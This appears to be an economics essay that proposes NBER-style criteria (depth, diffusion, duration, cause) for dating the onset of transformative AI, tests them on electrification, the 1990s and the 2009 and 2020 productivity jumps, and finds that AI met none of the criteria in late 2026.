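Real indicators are less closely linked than these identical groups, so the true chance is probably between 2% and 20%. The lab could narrow this range by simulating all 12 indicators together, with the correlations they had before 2020.

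Even if the 2% figure were reliable, it would be evidence only against the idea that nothing has changed since 2010, which few economists would defend. If we exclude the two indicators that continued their old trends, four of the remaining ten are elevated. That would happen by chance 12% of the time even if the indicators were independent.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does not combine the grades into a total and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". This reading of its table is right, because the elevated indicators mostly describe what the economy is investing in and who receives the income, while output and both productivity measures are neutral.

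### When theory disagrees about the direction

A dashboard also has to specify whether a rise or a fall in each indicator counts as evidence. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise faster and faster as a singularity approached, and counted its slow fall as a negative result. The Stanford lab expects the ratio to fall eventually, because each unit of capital would produce ever more output.

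The ratio of capital to output can rise or fall in the same economy, depending on whether capital is adjusted for quality. Suppose the number of machines grows 2% a year and each machine becomes 10% more productive, so effective capital, which counts both changes, grows about 12%. If labor is constant and capital's share is 40%, output grows 0.4 × 12, or 4.8%. Relative to output, effective capital then rises about 7% a year, while the number of machines falls about 3%. Nordhaus's prediction of a rising ratio refers to effective capital. Official capital statistics adjust for quality, but if they leave out much of the improvement in computers, the measured ratio could fall even as a singularity approached.

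The lab points out that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is extensive enough to raise output much. Companies might build data centers for years, raising the ratio of capital to output, before output surges and brings the ratio down. Since either a rise or a fall could be a sign of transformation, the lab was right to leave this indicator out.

Interest rates have a similar problem, but the lab kept them and counts high rates as evidence, following Chow and colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. If that model is right, the only grade that changed between May and July moved in the wrong direction.

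## Criteria that do not depend on one metric

The evidence on AI supports almost any onset date, depending on the metric and the rule applied to it.

| Metric | Rule | Onset date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | The long decline begins | About 1980 |
| Training compute | Growth speeds up | About 2010 |
| Epoch AI's capability index | Progress speeds up by at least half | 2024 |
| Jobs of workers aged 22–25 | Exposed occupations lose significant ground to others | 2024 |
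| Work done with AI | Passes 1% of all work | Mid-2025 to spring 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work | Pass half, counting occasional users | By the third quarter of 2026 |
| Technology firms' capital spending | Passes 1.5% of GDP, the telecommunications peak of the 1990s | 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Scores reach saturation | September 2026 |
| 100 most discussed mathematics problems | AI and people solve more in six months than in any earlier year | Second half of 2026 |
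| Employees who use AI daily | Pass half | Not yet |
| 30-year real interest rate | Rises 3 points above its level at the end of 2022 | Not yet |
| Labor productivity | Grows for a year at three times its average since 1947 | Not yet |
| World output | Grows 30% in a year | Not yet |

Much of the spread in dates arises because the metrics measure different stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places deployment between the existence of a capability and its effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will transform the economy. The table lists dates from 2024 onward for capability, dates in 2025 and 2026 for use at work, and no dates for output.

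We would expect this order if a transformation were coming. But a technology that mattered no more than the personal computer could produce the same order, so reaching the early stages does not guarantee reaching the later ones. The gaps between stages may be shorter than in the past, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and a capable AI might help deploy itself.

Some of the breaks have other causes. The labor share began to fall decades before generative AI, and part of the decline in young workers' jobs reversed a pandemic boom. The date also depends on how AI use is measured. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that Americans spent 5.3% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2026, nearly four times the 1.4% of work implied by Korinek and colleagues' estimates. On Harvard's measure, AI use probably passed 1% of work hours well before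 mid-2025.

### Averaging first or dating first

Economists can get a single recession date from many series by averaging the series into an index and dating the index, or by dating each series and averaging the dates. Stock and Watson (2010), in *Indicators for Dating Business Cycles*, compared the two methods on 270 monthly American series. The results were usually within a month of each other.

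Dating each series before combining them shows how much they disagree. *A multi-market approach to measuring the cycle* (Clements and Gao, 2014) gives an example with three series that peak in months 3, 5 and 7. The average is month 5, with a standard error of 1.2 months, so the peak could plausibly be anywhere from month 3 to month 7. If all three had peaked in month 5, the average would be the same, but without that uncertainty. An index would give a single month in both cases.

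An index also depends on its weights. Stock and Watson (2014), in *Estimating turning points using large data sets*, built one index that weighted industrial production at 58% and employment at 7%, and another that weighted them at 14% and 49%. The first index dated the January 1980 peak ten months earlier than the second did.

For AI this problem would be much worse. Suppose an analyst measures five indicators in standard deviations from their past averages and uses the mean as an index. The number of solved mathematics problems is about 21 standard deviations above its average. Even if the other four indicators had not moved, the index would be about 4.2, which would look like a dramatic change in all five.

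When the analyst dates first, an enormous break counts as one date, like any other. The difficulty is that some series regularly turn before others. Stock and Watson's 2010 paper handles this with a simple model:

turning date of a series = common date + the series' usual lag + noise

In their 2014 estimates, employment usually turned 2.7 months after the common date and personal income 2.0 months before it. An analyst can subtract these lags before averaging the dates. But estimating a usual lag requires many episodes, and there has been only one for AI, so nobody can separate its lags from noise. Electricity and information technology each took about 25 years to get from 1% diffusion to faster productivity growth. Adding 25 years to the date AI reached 1% diffusion gives a forecast of about 2050, based on only two cases.

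Don Harding and Adrian Pagan proposed another way to combine dates. As Clements and Gao describe it, the algorithm finds the median distance from each month to the turning points of the individual series, then picks the month where that median is closest to zero.

Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who set out the NBER's early method in 1946, warned against mechanically picking the middle of a cluster of dates. Romer and Romer quote their reasons: some series fall when activity rises, some behave erratically, and some lead at one turn and lag at the next. These are good reasons to choose the series carefully, but relying on judgment alone would be risky for AI, because many of the people judging have money at stake.

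### Why a median, and why it is still "not yet"

The mean of several dates is sensitive to outliers. For the recession that ended in March 1991, Stock and Watson found one large cluster of turning points between December 1990 and July 1991 and a smaller one, mostly employment series, in early 1992. The late cluster made the mean about two months later than the median and the mode (the most common date). They prefer the mode, which also changed least when they widened their search window for turning points. But estimating the mode requires many series. With only five dates there may be no cluster, so the median is the better choice.

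Suppose five families of indicators eventually show breaks: capability in 2024, investment in 2026, adoption in 2028, productivity in 2029 and jobs in 2031. Someone could argue for dating investment instead from around 2010, when training compute began growing faster, or jobs from around 1980, when the labor share began to decline.

| Dates used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, 2026, 2028, 2029, 2031 | 2028 | 2028 |
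| Investment moved to 2010 | 2024 | 2028 |
| Jobs moved to 1980 | 2017 | 2026 |

The first change does not affect the median because investment was already among the early dates. The second moves jobs from the late dates to the early ones, which shifts the median only to the next date in order but moves the mean by a decade.

A median can also handle families that have not changed yet, because an unknown future date is later than every date so far, and the median does not depend on how much later. If capability changed in 2024, investment changed in 2026 and the other three families have not changed, the third of the five dates is still in the future, so the median is "not yet".

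Leaving out the three missing dates would give an average of 2025, based entirely on test scores and spending. Clements and Gao warn that if the series that usually turns last has not turned within the period under study, an average of the others will be too early. They fill such gaps with expected values calculated from other episodes, which is impossible for AI.

The result still depends on what counts as a break. If adoption counted once AI did 1% of work, a third family would have a date and the median would be 2026. A 1% threshold is too low for this purpose, because even if AI did that work instantly, output per hour would rise only about 1%. But anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the data can pick one that gives the date they want.

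### A proposal

The following criteria are a proposal that no committee has adopted, and other people could reasonably choose different numbers. They combine the NBER's criteria of depth, diffusion and duration with a requirement that AI be the main cause.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Depth | Output per hour in the whole economy is at least 25% above its old trend |
| Diffusion | Growth has sped up in industries that produce at least half of output, and four of the five families have dates |
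| Duration | Faster growth has lasted three years, or one year if it exceeds 10% |
| Cause | AI accounts for at least half of the gain |

The depth test uses the gap between actual output per hour and the level that the old trend would have reached:

gap = [(1 + new growth rate) ÷ (1 + old growth rate)]^years − 1

A threshold for the gap works for both fast and slow transitions, whereas a threshold for the growth rate would miss a mild acceleration that lasted for generations. With an old trend of 2.2% a year, the wait would be:

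| New growth in output per hour | Years until the gap reaches 25% |
|---|---|
| 3.2% | 23 |
| 4.4% | 10.5 |
| 6.6% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 30% | 0.9 |

A dating panel has to measure the gap between similar points in the business cycle, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The shorter duration required for very fast growth follows the NBER's reasoning about the brief recession of 2020. The NBER's committee decides whether two downturns belong to the same recession by looking at the length and strength of the recovery between them. If growth surges, fades and surges again, a dating panel could likewise look at the length and depth of the lull to decide whether the surges belong together.

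Each family gets one vote, under a rule that the panel publishes before it sees the results.

| Family | Rule for receiving a date |
|---|---|
| Investment | Capital spending by the five big technology firms passes 1.5% of GDP |
| Capability | Progress on a broad index speeds up by at least half |
| Adoption | People use AI in at least 10% of work hours |
| Jobs | Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI falls 5% |
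| Productivity | Output per hour rises 25% above its old trend |

For capability and productivity, the date is when the faster pace began, though the panel can recognize it only later. For the others, it is when the series crosses the threshold.

Counting each group of related indicators once prevents closely related series from outweighing the rest. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 12 indicators, for example, include three about the makeup of the capital stock, three about capital's share of income, three about output and productivity, two about energy and one about interest rates. In July, six of the 12 were elevated. If each group is assigned its middle grade, or the lower grade where two tie for the middle, two of the five groups were elevated. If each group independently had a 20% chance of being elevated, two or more would be elevated 26% of the time. If the 12 indicators were instead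 treated as independent, each with the same 20% chance, six or more would be elevated only 2% of the time.

Removing any one family should also leave the panel with an onset date, so the proposal requires four dates rather than three. With three dates and two "not yets", removing a date leaves two of each, and the median falls between a year and "not yet". With four dates, the median is still a year whichever family is removed.

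In the earlier example, where all five families had dates, removing one family at a time gives medians from 2027 to mid-2028. The panel would widen that range to account for the uncertainty in each family's own date, then publish it as the onset interval. When the rise in productivity growth is mild, the uncertainty in its date can exceed a decade.

The panel would store every data vintage it used so that others could repeat its decision. Without the stored figures, nobody could later tell whether a wrong announcement came from a bad rule or from bad data. Revisions can be large. The revision of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 was larger than economists in a Reuters poll had expected, according to Mutikani, and it changed the annualized fall in labor costs per unit of output from 0.7% to 2.0%.

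People who cannot wait years for a date could use a separate provisional alarm. It would go off when three of the five families had dates, or when output per hour rose 10% in four quarters while hours worked did not fall. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points at annual rates, a 10% rise over a year is more than five standard deviations above normal. The condition on hours guards against false alarms in recessions, when firms often cut workers faster than output falls.

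The panel would wait for one more data release before raising an alarm. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* reconstructs the turning points that economists could have called from the figures first published, and finds that waiting for one more quarter of GDP data, or one more month of monthly indicators, helps reduce the risk of error. The panel could withdraw an alarm without embarrassment, because an alarm would not be an onset date.

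### The criteria applied to past episodes

Electrification is the hardest of the American cases. From 1919 to 1929, labor productivity in manufacturing grew 5.1% a year, compared with 1.5% before the war. At those rates, productivity is 25% above the prewar trend after a little over six years and 42% above it by the end of the decade. Nearly every manufacturing industry shared in the gains. A panel concerned only with factories would therefore have announced a transformation around 1925 and dated its onset to about 1919, though it would have had to decide how much of the gain came from electricity and how much from the changed labor market.

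The case fails for the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity in the private domestic economy rose 22% over the decade, so the gap would have been only 22% even if productivity had not been growing beforehand. This is consistent with Karnofsky's standard, under which a change on the scale of electricity is not enough.

The late 1990s fail by a wider margin. Output grew about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3%, and ended roughly 10% above its old trend. Some of that gap came from an increase in total hours worked, so the gap in output per hour was smaller. Economists at the time also disagreed about how widely the improvement had spread. The provisional alarm might well have gone off, because computers were improving quickly, many people used them at work, and telecommunications investment was at its peak.

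The 2009 productivity jump did not last. By late 2019, output per hour was about 8% lower than it would have been had it grown 2.2% a year since late 2007. The 2020 jump added about 4% beyond normal growth, and some of that soon disappeared. Both episodes fail the depth and duration criteria, and both can be explained without new technology.

| Episode | Depth | Diffusion | Duration | Technology as main cause |
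|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification, 1920s | Only in manufacturing | Broad in manufacturing, weaker elsewhere | Yes | Uncertain |
| Information technology, 1990s | No | Disputed at first | Yes | Probably |
| Productivity jump, 2009 | No | Not needed to decide | No | No |
| Productivity jump, 2020 | No | Not needed to decide | No | No |

These results are limited evidence that the criteria work, because the criteria ought to reject all four episodes, and a rule that could never be met would reject them too. Anyone who chooses 25% today also knows how the episodes ended, and could have picked the figure to fit them.

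The criteria should identify the Industrial Revolution as transformative, and the depth test does, but the date depends on the model. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred version, growth was 2% a decade before 1810 and 5% after, so the gap from the earlier trend would have reached 25% around 1887 if the faster pace had continued beyond their data. With land's importance held fixed, the rates were 3% and 16%, and the gap reached 25% around 1829. If the panel instead counted from 1600, when growth began from a rate of zero, the gap would have reached 25% by about 1713, long before steam power could have been the cause. The depth test can therefore detect a slow transformation, but perhaps only after most people who lived through its beginning have died.

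### AI in late 2026

AI meets none of the four criteria. Output per hour is about 5% above the trend of the previous business cycle and less than 1% above the long-run trend.

The gains are not widespread either, as Çakır Melek and Miller's industry figures showed. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, compared with 0.1% in the previous cycle.

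Duration is harder to judge because faster growth has lasted for some years only if the count starts before AI was in wide use. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the pickup in productivity probably reflects factors older than generative AI. They find that the effects on the labor market so far look small and mixed. They still expect the technology to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

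The Harvard figures allow for a slightly larger contribution from AI. In August, users saved time equal to 2.1% of all work hours. If they spent all of it producing more, output per hour would be about 2.1% higher, which is roughly half of the extra growth since 2022 in CSIS's comparison with the years before the pandemic. This is an upper estimate because some of the saved time presumably goes to breaks or to checking and redoing other work. The estimate is still too large to dismiss, and it adds to the evidence that national statistics could soon contain an effect worth measuring.

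| Family | Latest evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress 1.9 times as fast on Epoch AI's index | 2024 |
| Investment | Forecast of 2.4% of GDP for the year | 2026 |
| Adoption | 5.3% of work hours | Not yet |
| Jobs | Employment in the most exposed occupations up about 4% since November 2022 | Not yet |
| Productivity | At most about 5% above trend | Not yet |

AI has two of the five dates. The provisional alarm requires three, and an onset date requires four. Adoption looks closest to becoming the third. An alarm based on capability, investment and adoption would show that AI was powerful and widely used, but there would be no evidence yet that it had changed economic output.

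### Objections

Giving each family an equal vote is also a choice of weights. When Stock and Watson gave equal weight to their four classes of series, the averages and medians moved by less than half a month, although two of the modes changed substantially. But they had hundreds of turning points, and a panel with only five families is much more sensitive to grouping. If it split capability into mathematics and programming and merged adoption with jobs, three of the five families would have dates and the median would no longer be "not yet". Since no grouping is neutral, the panel could publish the result under several. The depth requirement would still prevent an announcement based on test scores and spending alone.

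Companies could manipulate published targets, for example by training their models for the tests in the capability index or by counting any software with a chatbot as AI. Keeping the rules secret would be worse, because nobody could then check whether the panel had followed them. It would help to use data that AI companies do not produce, such as national time-use surveys, which would be much harder for a company to influence than a benchmark. In a column for the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), the economist Diane Coyle recommends tracking energy consumption, labor market shifts, data use and the adoption of AI agents, and says that surveys of how people spend their time at home and at work could also be useful.

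A fast transition could also be well under way before the panel dated it. At 30% growth, output per hour would pass the depth threshold in about 11 months, but the panel would need a full year of data and time to review it. The revised productivity figures for July to September 2026 came out on December 8, more than two months after the quarter ended. An economy growing 30% a year would grow by about 5% in that time. Even if the panel worked as fast as the NBER did in 2020, it would be too slow for someone who needed to act within weeks.

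The most serious omission is change that economic data do not record. A government could use AI to gain a decisive military advantage, or an AI could cause a catastrophe, while productivity followed its old trend. Karnofsky's long definition explicitly allows for transitions driven by weapons or surveillance. Adding a sixth family would not solve this, because no regular data series tracks the balance of power and governments keep much of the evidence secret.

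A better arrangement would let the panel issue a separate finding for military and political change, with written reasons and no numerical threshold. Historians can date nuclear weapons to 1945 without productivity statistics because the United States used the bombs openly. Under any dating procedure, a secret advantage might become visible only when it was too late to respond.

### Who should act on the alarm

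Whether to act on the provisional alarm or wait for the onset date depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that a transformation has begun, acting makes sense when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the cost of missing a real transformation. For a safety regulator who thinks that a miss would be 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. For a budget office that thinks a false alarm would be four times as costly as a miss, it is 80%.

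Safety regulators, military planners and emergency planners should therefore prefer early alarms, and many should watch capability directly without waiting for three families. Their precautions need to be cheap enough to repeat, since some alarms will be false. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that labor and education officials can track economic transformation instead, because it gives them more time to observe and adjust. That seems right for permanent changes to schools or unemployment insurance, but less convincing for help to young workers, who could lose several years of experience before the national figures changed.

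Budget forecasters, courts interpreting a contract and people settling long-range forecasts have more reason to wait for certainty. A government that spends the proceeds of a productivity boom before it arrives has to borrow the money, and a court cannot easily restore rights it ended by mistake. Historians can wait the longest and will have the best data.
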